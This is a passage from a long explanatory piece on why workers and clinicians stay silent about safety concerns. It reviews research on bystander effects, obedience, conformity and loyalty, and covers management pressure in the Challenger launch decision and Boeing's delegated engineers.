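The same thing happens with problems at work that everybody knows about. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that the more widely known a piece of information was among employees, the less responsible each felt for taking it to a manager. The researchers expected this especially where colleagues got on well with managers, because someone else was then well placed to speak. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the research covered 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, followed by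 experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The pattern remained after controlling for how safe and how useful people thought it was to speak, so fear and a sense of futility don't fully explain it.

Having several people check for errors can have a similar effect in hospitals. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* describes a small study in which clinicians seemed to feel less accountable because they were used to catching one another's errors and relied on a colleague to notice.

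### When the danger is plain

Later research confirms that people help less when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* summarises a 1981 review in which about 75% of people helped when alone and fewer than 53% did so in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a standardised difference of −0.35, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people are readier to act in a dangerous emergency because they recognise it faster and are more alarmed by it.

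In an earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues, participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had another person with them, the British Psychological Society reported. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Having another person there made much less difference when it was clear what was happening.

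Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard and colleagues found a similar pattern in street surveillance recordings of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. According to their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, bystanders were 19 times more likely to step in when the people in conflict were being aggressive than when they were not. The severity of the aggression made no further difference. Part of the increase is unsurprising, because there is little to interrupt before the aggression begins. Still, the result suggests that people respond more to a visible change from safe to dangerous than to the degree of danger.

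Many hazards at work never produce such a moment. A low dose of chemotherapy looks the same on the hundredth patient as on the first, and its effects may take years to appear. Fischer and colleagues also found that the bystander effect was weaker among people who knew one another, as coworkers do, but stronger when the risk of stepping in was not physical. People who speak up at work mostly risk embarrassment or a damaged relationship.

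### Doubt in clinical work

According to the 26 studies in the review of hospital professionals, the ambiguity of the clinical situation is an important influence on whether staff speak up. Staff also hesitate when they feel they know too little, and they worry about appearing incompetent. Most of the studies asked people about their reasons and did not measure how much each reason mattered.

In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, David Schwappach and Katrin Gehring asked 1,013 Swiss oncology staff to rate four imagined errors on seven-point scales. Each extra point of difficulty in deciding how to react was associated with a 0.30-point drop in the stated likelihood of speaking up, while each extra point of perceived harm was associated with a 0.18-point rise. At those rates, five more points of perceived harm would offset three more points of difficulty.

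These figures don't establish that doubt causes silence, because the same people supplied all the ratings, and somebody who dislikes confrontation may both find the decision hard and expect to say nothing. People can also struggle to decide how to react when the danger is obvious. Staff gave all four errors almost the same average harm rating, between 5.6 and 5.8, but they found it harder to decide what to do about a colleague who had not disinfected their hands than about a broken rule in preparing medication. Only 68% said they would speak up about the hand hygiene, compared with 90% for the medication error.

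Schwappach and Gehring randomly varied some details of the stories, which gives better evidence of cause. The likelihood of speaking up was 0.28 points lower when the nurses in the story had broken the medication rule before and earlier discussion had not helped. The same detail made no difference in a story about a lumbar puncture. Expecting that speaking up will achieve nothing can therefore discourage people, but not in every situation.

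*When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of nurses' intuition, reports that fear of a wrong decision leads some nurses to wait, which can delay rescue. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a 2026 review, describes similar doubts among nurses deciding whether a patient is getting worse and needs an emergency team. One wondered, "Am I overreacting here?" Another recalled that, after a patient had fainted and recovered, the team asked why anyone had called. Nurse managers in *The ideal-reality gap*, an interview study, said that whoever raises a problem often has to solve it, which can discourage people from speaking up even when everyone agrees with the concern.

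In surveys from Asia, silence is closely linked to the feeling that speaking up is futile. *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?* (Kim, Nishino and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 474 staff at a Malaysian hospital. Those who scored high on resignation, the feeling that raising concerns is difficult and changes nothing, had 4.7 times the odds of frequently withholding them. Staff who felt psychologically safe had somewhat lower odds of silence, but the difference could have been due to chance. In Ahn and Kim's survey of Korean nurses, resignation and silence had a correlation of 0.45.

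The questionnaire used in both surveys probably exaggerates the link between resignation and silence. One of its three statements about resignation is that safety concerns are difficult to bring up, which is close to a description of silence itself. Resignation was also almost unrelated to how often people spoke up in either country.

Experience may help explain that second result. Korean nurses who had worked on patient safety tasks spoke up more than the others, but they were also more discouraged that nothing changed afterwards (an average of 4.5 out of 7, against 3.9). In Malaysia, senior staff likewise spoke up more and felt more resigned. People who raise many concerns have more chances to see their concerns ignored. Neither survey can show whether discouraged staff later stop speaking up.

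### Ambiguity as an excuse

Doubt can be convenient as well as an honest obstacle. In 2007 the behavioural researchers Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment in which students could take $6 and leave an anonymous partner with $1, or take $5 and give the partner $5 as well. When students knew how their choice would affect their partner, 74% took the $5.

In another version, students did not know which choice was better for the partner. There was an even chance that taking $6 would leave the partner with $5, in which case their interests did not conflict. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% chose not to. When taking $6 did hurt the partner, only 38% of students took $5 instead. Dana and his colleagues called the freedom uncertainty gave these students "moral wiggle room". Many had apparently been fair because they found it hard to see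 themselves as fair while knowingly taking the extra money, not because they cared much about the partner's share.

The original groups were small, with 19 students in the first version and 32 in the second, but other researchers have reproduced the result. In 2014 Zachary Grossman found that fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when it was the default. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The chance to remain ignorant reduced the share of generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

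At work, the equivalent of leaving the button alone is not opening a test report or not asking what happened to earlier patients. Someone who avoids information this way never forms a definite concern, so a survey of people who kept quiet about their concerns would miss them. The comparison is imperfect because the students earned an extra dollar by staying ignorant and the information was free, whereas a nurse who doesn't check a dose may not have time. An outsider can rarely tell whether the nurse is avoiding the information or is too busy to check.

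### Who has to prove what

The effect of uncertainty depends on whether work goes ahead unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or stops until someone shows that it is safe. Lawyers call the duty to supply this evidence the burden of proof. In the United States, for example, the maker of a new medicine must show that it is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a regulator who wants to remove a dietary supplement from sale must show that it is unsafe.

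The burden of proof can silence people without changing anyone's view of the danger. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that a part will fail. If managers will delay until someone has resolved the doubt, speaking up has a fair chance of working, say r = 0.5. With the earlier costs, the threshold for speaking up is then 0.25, so the engineer speaks. If managers will delay only for proof of danger, raising a suspicion is less likely to work. With r = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, so the engineer says nothing. Before the Challenger launch, engineers felt that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe.

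People may impose this burden of proof on themselves. Kim and colleagues cite research from Hong Kong in which doctors would speak up only when they had a strong justification. A doctor who follows that rule will stay silent about most dangers early on, when the evidence is weakest and there is the most time to act.

Requiring proof of safety has drawbacks too. Nobody can prove that an operation or a flight carries no risk, so a strict requirement would stop all work. Delay can also do harm, for example to a patient whose cancer grows while staff recheck a correct dose. A workable rule has to specify how much evidence of safety is enough, but staff can still disagree about whether they have it.

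### When silence is sound judgement

With any threshold above zero, some concerns are not worth raising. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 unusual prescriptions are wrong, and a pharmacist doubts 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. She will doubt 9 wrong prescriptions and 99 correct ones, so each doubt has about an 8% chance of being right. That is far below the personal threshold of 25% in the earlier example but just above the hospital's 6%. By the hospital's threshold, she should ask every time, although she would be wrong eleven times for each time she was right.

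Those false alarms take time, and they can also make doctors tire of her questions and stop listening, which lowers r. At r = 0.2, the hospital's own threshold rises to 3/22, or about 14%, and her doubts are no longer worth raising even for the hospital. Real figures will differ, but a workplace that wants staff to speak up about slight suspicions has to keep taking those suspicions seriously even when most turn out to be mistaken.

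Staff can often reduce the uncertainty before they decide. Some nurses in the studies of hospital professionals collected facts before raising problems that were not urgent. The pharmacist could look up the protocol, or ask a colleague to read the prescription without saying what worried her, so that her doubt didn't influence the second opinion. Waiting for more evidence makes sense while the harm is slow or reversible. It is much riskier when a patient is getting worse, because the emergency team may be too late by the time the nurse is sure.

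## How do authority and colleagues affect who speaks up?

A nurse who has checked a dose and is sure it is wrong may still face a senior doctor who tells her to give it and colleagues who seem content to go along. Psychologists have studied these two pressures since the 1950s, usually by giving people an improper order, or surrounding them with others who give a wrong answer, and counting how many comply.

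### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant to act as a teacher and test a learner in the next room on pairs of words. For every mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that apparently gave the learner a stronger electric shock, through 30 levels from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he cried out as if in pain, demanded to be released and eventually fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with a series of set phrases.

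In this basic version, 25 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. That was about 500 times the rate that psychiatrists had estimated after reading the procedure, according to Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*. But Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied enormously between them. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end, so most people refused at some point. These are some of the results:

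| What happened in this version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The learner was in the next room and cried out (basic version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
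| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

When participants in Milgram's obedience experiments could choose the shock level, almost none chose the highest, so they were not looking for an excuse to hurt someone. They obeyed more when the experimenter was nearby and less when the learner was nearby. Obedience was highest when participants did only part of the task. Hospital work is usually divided in this way, with one person prescribing a drug, another dispensing it and a third injecting it.

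Obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two fellow teachers refused to continue, but rose only to 72.5% when two urged the participant to continue, a rise that could be due to chance. The groups were too small to detect modest effects, so the drop to 47.5% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office could also have been chance, though it is often cited as proof that prestige matters.

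Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure. Since a 2009 replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, they have often stopped at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out. Burger found that 70% of his participants were willing to go further. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reported that 36 of 40 people in Poland pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 who had first taught the learner the material. The difference was not statistically significant. The study left out the learner's demand to be released, so its participants had less reason to stop than Milgram's or Burger's.

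### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. But many of his participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, according to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*. These participants seem to have given the shocks despite believing they were wrong.

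Other participants may have thought the shocks were harmless. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews that 91 participants gave immediately after Milgram's experiment, and most said they doubted that anyone had been seriously hurt, the British Psychological Society reported. Someone who has just given another person dangerous-looking shocks has an obvious motive for saying this, so we can't tell from the interviews how many believed it at the time. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that textbooks have left out most of these doubts and that Milgram edited his well-known film to play down resistance.

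The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed that people kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter's purpose. On this view, called engaged followership, participants believed they were helping science and accepted the shocks as an unpleasant part of a worthwhile project. *Shock Treatment* describes a study in which present-day observers read about Milgram's versions of the experiment and estimated how much they would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. These estimates are guesses by people who did not take part in the experiments, but obedience had been higher in versions where the observers expected to identify with the experimenter and lower where they expected to identify with the learner.

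Direct tests have given the theory limited support. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022), researchers told some participants that an unpleasant online task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, which the researchers expected to seem less like real science. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in two studies but not in a third. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), participants received orders to give a victim real, mildly painful shocks. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as the rest.

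Milgram's recordings also fit the theory poorly. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 sessions and found that participants who went to 450 volts skipped or spoiled part of the memory test in 48.4% of the shock sequences (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). They often read out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it, whereas anyone who cared about the memory study would have waited. Participants who eventually refused broke the procedure in only 30.6% of sequences, but the two figures are not fully comparable because these participants left before the later stages, when violations were most common.

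A simpler explanation is that people dread telling an authority to his face that he is wrong. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of about 55% of participants continued to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11% where it did not. Those versions also differed in other ways, so confrontation may not explain the whole gap. If this explanation is right, someone can be certain that an order is wrong, have no sympathy with its purpose, and still carry it out to avoid a confrontation.

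### Nurses and an unauthorised dose

Unlike Milgram's participants, nurses have professional rules to follow. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which a man telephoned 22 nurses on their wards. He gave a false name, said he was a doctor, and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, promising to sign for it later. The researchers had invented the drug, and its label gave a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. It was not on the hospital's approved list, and official guidelines forbade giving it in these circumstances. Twenty-one of the nurses would have given the dose if the researchers had not stopped them.

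About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The others missed it because they failed to check, so a rule about speaking up would not have prevented their mistake. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, few nurses who only answered a questionnaire about the situation expected to comply, and several investigators had not expected many nurses to comply.

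Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment in 1977, but used Valium, a drug that nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to one another as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of revision cards.

The fall from 95% to 11% is too large to be chance, even with so few nurses. But Rank and Jacobson both used a drug familiar to nurses, Valium, and let them consult colleagues, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A nurse could recognise an excessive dose from her own knowledge of the drug or by asking a colleague. According to JoVE, a separate 1995 study by Krackow and Blass found that nurses who refused improper orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied.

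### Trainees and a senior's wrong order

A consultant has more power over a trainee than a stranger on the telephone has over a nurse. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested Canadian anaesthesia residents (doctors training as specialists) in a simulated emergency. An actor played a consultant who had supposedly just joined their hospital and whom they could expect to work with in their next rotation. The consultant ordered a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused one. Most of the residents gave the blood.

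Sydor and colleagues randomly assigned residents to a team that behaved either very hierarchically or more equally. Both groups challenged the consultant weakly, and to about the same degree. Final-year residents challenged effectively, but second-year residents typically asked one question or stated one concern and then dropped the matter. The more equal team may have made no difference because a few minutes of friendly behaviour could not undo what residents had learnt over years.

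Their interviews support that explanation. One interviewee said that hierarchy is "embedded into you from day one of medical training". Another deliberately phrased an objection as a question so that the consultant would not feel challenged. Most thought they would have acted the same way with a real patient. Even after the researchers explained how to challenge a senior colleague, some said they would still avoid conflict.

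Trainees do not always defer. *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* (Beament and Mercer, 2016) describes a simulation in which a consultant made a scripted mistake while a patient was having trouble breathing. Anaesthetists with one or two years of training challenged the mistake effectively, and those with two years did so faster. They may have differed from the Canadian residents because of the kind of mistake involved. A blocked airway visibly gets worse, and everyone agrees on the goal. A resident who gave a transfusion, however, could believe that the consultant was putting the patient's survival first, because a transfusion can save a life.

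How often staff appear to stay silent in a simulation also depends on what its designers count as speaking up. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians made deliberate errors in 13 simulations, and the more junior team members mostly challenged them indirectly. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, counted only direct challenges, partly because a senior can easily brush off a question. The oncologist at St Vincent's brushed off staff's questions about the carboplatin dose. But a tactful question can work with a senior who is willing to listen, and it is much less risky for a junior, so a strict definition will make staff look more silent than they are.

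### What people predict and what they do

Participants in all these experiments could refuse, but they had no obvious way to report the person in charge. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange gave participants a way to do so in an experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam, published in 2012. An experimenter described a study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend a long time with almost nothing to see or hear, and made clear that it was dangerous. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit other students, without mentioning the risks. Students could report the study to the university's ethics committee by filling in a form and putting it in a mailbox, both provided in the room.

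Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, only 4% expected to write the message, about a third expected to refuse, and nearly two-thirds expected to report the experimenter. The three groups of students who had faced the request did not differ significantly on the personality measures, so the researchers could not use those measures to tell in advance who would speak up.

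The gap between 4% and 77% is among the largest in this field, but overconfidence may not explain all of it. Students who read about the request saw the whole story at once, and being asked what they would do may have hinted that something was wrong. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) acknowledge this problem in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, a follow-up with 600 students in Palermo. In that study, 86% of those who read about the request predicted that they would refuse, but 21% of those who faced it alone did.

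The follow-up also tested what makes refusal easier. When two actors posing as students objected aloud and refused, 76% of participants refused as well. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% refused, not clearly more than the 21% among students who were told nothing about earlier refusals. Hearing about an absent dissenter therefore did much less to encourage refusal than having dissenters in the room, although the actors also gave reasons and would have seen a participant comply.

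Not everyone who refused had moral reasons. When the experimenter added that writers would have to attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused. One of them thought the research was valuable but did not want to attend the meetings. Of those who had already turned down someone else's outrageous request, 42% also refused the experimenter, which suggests one small refusal makes the next easier.

### The pressure of colleagues

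Colleagues can influence someone without having any authority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the group was working with Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. According to Lönnqvist, when this happened participants went along with the group about 32% of the time and answered independently the other 68%. About 75% of participants went along at least once.

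When participants in Asch's line experiments wrote their answers privately, far fewer followed the group. Most of those who conformed had apparently seen the lines correctly but did not want to stand out. In the smoke-filled room experiment, by contrast, other people's calm changed what participants thought was happening. Some of Asch's participants did start to doubt their own eyes, however, and the right answer in clinical work is rarely as clear as it was in his experiments. Violato and colleagues cite research in which health students misreported a patient's vital signs to match what others in their group had said.

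In Asch's conformity experiments, participants gave only about a quarter as many wrong answers when they had one ally in the group who answered correctly. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer also reduced errors. When the ally switched to the majority's answers partway through, errors rose almost to the level seen without an ally. Somebody who raises a concern with a colleague's backing may therefore fall silent if that colleague gives in.

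Of these experiments, only Asch's shows the effect of a single ally, because Milgram and the Palermo researchers each used two dissenters. Asch's participants also risked only embarrassment, over a judgement about the length of a line. At work, an ally may be penalised along with the person who speaks up, so allies may be harder to find.

### Loyalty and fairness

People may also stay quiet because they think it is right to protect their colleagues. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young argued in 2013 that whistleblowing involves a conflict between fairness, which requires people to treat a colleague's wrongdoing as they would anyone else's, and loyalty, which calls for standing by the colleague. They asked people to describe a time they had witnessed unethical behaviour. Those who had reported it wrote more about fairness and justice, while those who hadn't reported it wrote more about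 loyalty.

People may have come up with these accounts afterwards to justify their decisions. Waytz and his colleagues therefore had some participants write an essay about the importance of fairness and others about the importance of loyalty. The fairness group was more willing to report wrongdoing than the loyalty group. This is better evidence that the values affect the decision, though it cannot show how long the effect of a short essay would last on a ward or in an office.

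The same three psychologists later found that employees' concern for others and their loyalty were both linked to whether they blew the whistle, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the survey with 150 people who believed it was about workplaces in general. These people greatly overestimated how much features of the organisation would matter. But reporting wrongdoing may lead employees to see themselves as more caring, so the link could run in the other direction.

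Loyalty can encourage people to speak up as well as to stay silent. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that loyal members of an organisation are more likely to complain, because they would rather see it improve than leave. A pharmacist loyal to the hospital may report a dangerous dose to protect it, while one loyal mainly to the oncologist may not. Loyal staff are more likely to speak up when colleagues treat a concern as help rather than betrayal.

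### Fear and futility

Employees give both fear and futility as reasons for silence. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in 2003, 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would think badly of them or that a relationship would suffer. About a quarter said that speaking up would have made no difference.

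Interviews show which reasons people mention, but not which ones predict their behaviour. In the Malaysian survey, resignation predicted silence much better than a lack of psychological safety did. By contrast, when Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan combined many earlier studies in 2021, they found that psychological safety was more closely linked to silence than to speaking up, while people's belief that they could make a difference was more closely linked to speaking up.

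Across the broader evidence, fear better predicts whether people hold concerns back, while a sense that speaking up is futile better predicts how rarely they do it. These are separate outcomes because the same person can raise some concerns and withhold others, as many of the Ibero-American trainees did. The ranking is tentative because the Asian results contradict it and most of the studies are surveys in which the same people report both their feelings and their behaviour. The studies also measure silence in many different ways, as *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* shows.

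Reducing fear may achieve little where people expect speaking up to change nothing. In the decision rule used earlier, suppose that speaking has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm (r = 0.1), with H = 100, C = 5 and F = 10 as before. The threshold for speaking is then 15/20, or 75%. Removing C, the personal downside of speaking, lowers the threshold to 10/20, or 50%. Raising r to 0.5 with C still at 5 lowers it to 25%. Fear could matter more with other numbers, but a manager who thanks people for their concerns and never acts on them does not raise r.

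Research on whistleblowing by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and others, summarised by the British Psychological Society, suggests that people are discouraged from speaking up when coworkers dismiss what they have seen, and encouraged when they believe they have some leverage over the organisation. A coworker who says "that's nothing" makes speaking up more embarrassing and makes success seem less likely.

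### Strangers and careers

Nearly all the experiments lasted less than an hour and involved people who expected never to meet again. Participants could refuse Milgram's experimenter without lasting consequences and still keep their payment. Professionals who challenge a superior may need a reference from that person or have to share an office with them for years. People who obey in a laboratory might therefore obey even more readily at work.

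Long relationships can also make speaking up easier, because professionals learn over time which senior people welcome questions. They know the rules of their job, just as the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study knew about Valium. They can wait a day, check the facts and find an ally, while Milgram's participants had to decide within seconds. They may also know the people at risk, and Milgram's participants were much less willing to harm a friend or relative than a stranger.

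The experiments are therefore better evidence of what changes people's behaviour than of how many professionals would stay silent. Dissenting colleagues had large effects in Connecticut in the 1960s and in Palermo half a century later, despite different tasks and authorities, so they probably influence people at work too. The obedience rates cannot be applied to workplaces in the same way, because they ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% in Milgram's laboratory alone and none of his participants depended on the experimenter for a salary.

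## What happens when safety staff are pressed by their own management?

Safety staff are hired to find, assess or limit the dangers of what their own employer makes or does, so they have little reason to doubt that they should raise concerns. But they depend on management for their salary, and they can face management pressure, meaning explicit or implied signals from superiors that a safety judgement should give way to schedule, cost or competition.

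### How the pressure arrives

A manager can press safety staff without ordering anyone to approve something dangerous. Deadlines add pressure because the cost of a delay is easier to see than the accident it may have prevented. The pressure grows if the manager who wants the product shipped also decides the inspector's pay or promotion. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alleged that Boeing managers had harassed staff to inspect aircraft faster and had threatened to replace them. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the FAA also said that Boeing refused to interview a "highly qualified manager" for a promotion because that manager had reported undue pressure.

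Managers can also demand proof of danger where they would normally demand proof of safety, or declare a disputed safety question a business decision. The people who know most about the danger then no longer make the final decision. Both happened the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger.

### The Challenger teleconference

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from participants' testimony.

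That afternoon, Thiokol engineers in Utah had learnt that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C). In a first call, at 5:45 p.m., they told Marshall they were worried about the O-rings. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, took this as advice to delay and suggested alerting more senior NASA managers. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he did not pass them on to those managers.

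The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold would make the O-rings harder and slower to seal. After the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), he had seen jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Somebody pointed out that this had also happened on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had looked much worse. But when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

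Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Thiokol's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, backed him. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reading of the data and later accepted that he might have said their limit could delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point the engineers had in effect stopped the launch.

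Lund testified that Marshall rejected his reasoning and asked Thiokol to consider other points. Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol kept its line muted for about half an hour.

Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told the group in Utah that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly went back over his photographs. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. The managers also noted, in favour of launching, that O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed in tests. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

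At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. At 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that the matter was settled. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the Thiokol engineers opposed the launch. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' continuing opposition.

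Boisjoly stopped arguing that night because he felt he had done all he could and that managers were entitled to decide, but he did not change his mind. It is less clear whether Lund changed his mind. He told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its managers had tried and failed to prove the motor would fail.

The flight records held stronger evidence than the engineers presented. Much of the argument that night was about two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look like a poor predictor of damage. The Rogers Commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those with no damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the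 seven damaged ones would have been (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300.

### Gradual acceptance or deliberate pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the causes of the decision went back years. Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable, and let flights continue. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known flaw because it has repeatedly not led to disaster. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures in an organisation used to tight schedules, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Those procedures favoured numerical evidence, which Boisjoly didn't have.

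Much of the testimony fits this account. In 1985 Marshall placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Boisjoly had also accepted the flaw within limits, and he used one of his charts that night to explain why it had been reasonable to keep flying in normal conditions.

A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Even with a 10% risk per flight, it would be about 8%.

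The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view that managers failed to prevent a predictable accident has dominated discussion ever since. The Online Ethics Center also says Lund gave way to pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. The managers disagreed. Mason testified that Hardy's remark about being appalled made little difference to him, and NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

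Vaughan's account explains why experienced people were willing to fly with a joint that had leaked before. Pressure from an important customer explains better than it does why Lund's recommendation was reversed within hours, when the managers had learnt little new. However, the witnesses knew they might be blamed for seven deaths, so their testimony can't settle whether any manager privately thought the launch was unsafe. If Vaughan is right, replacing those managers would not have been enough, because honest successors would have inherited the same view of the joint.

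### Boeing's delegated engineers

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, some Boeing employees represent the government as well as their employer. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, the FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer approve designs and aircraft on the agency's behalf. These employees routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large airliners, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

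In December 2015, before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could disrupt MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* says that colleagues dismissed the concern. Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty sensor and decided that pilots could cope. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS in the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

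In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed more than 520 of its delegated staff. The House committee reports that 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and that 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They named heavy workloads, schedules and their own dual role as causes. In the same survey, 29% were "concerned about consequences" if they reported pressure, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on a pilots' forum. Boeing's chief executive later stressed to Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but people who know the procedure can still be afraid to use it.

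| Survey of Boeing's delegated staff | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, run by Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019, run by Boeing | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022, run by an outside firm | 13.9% | 24.1% |

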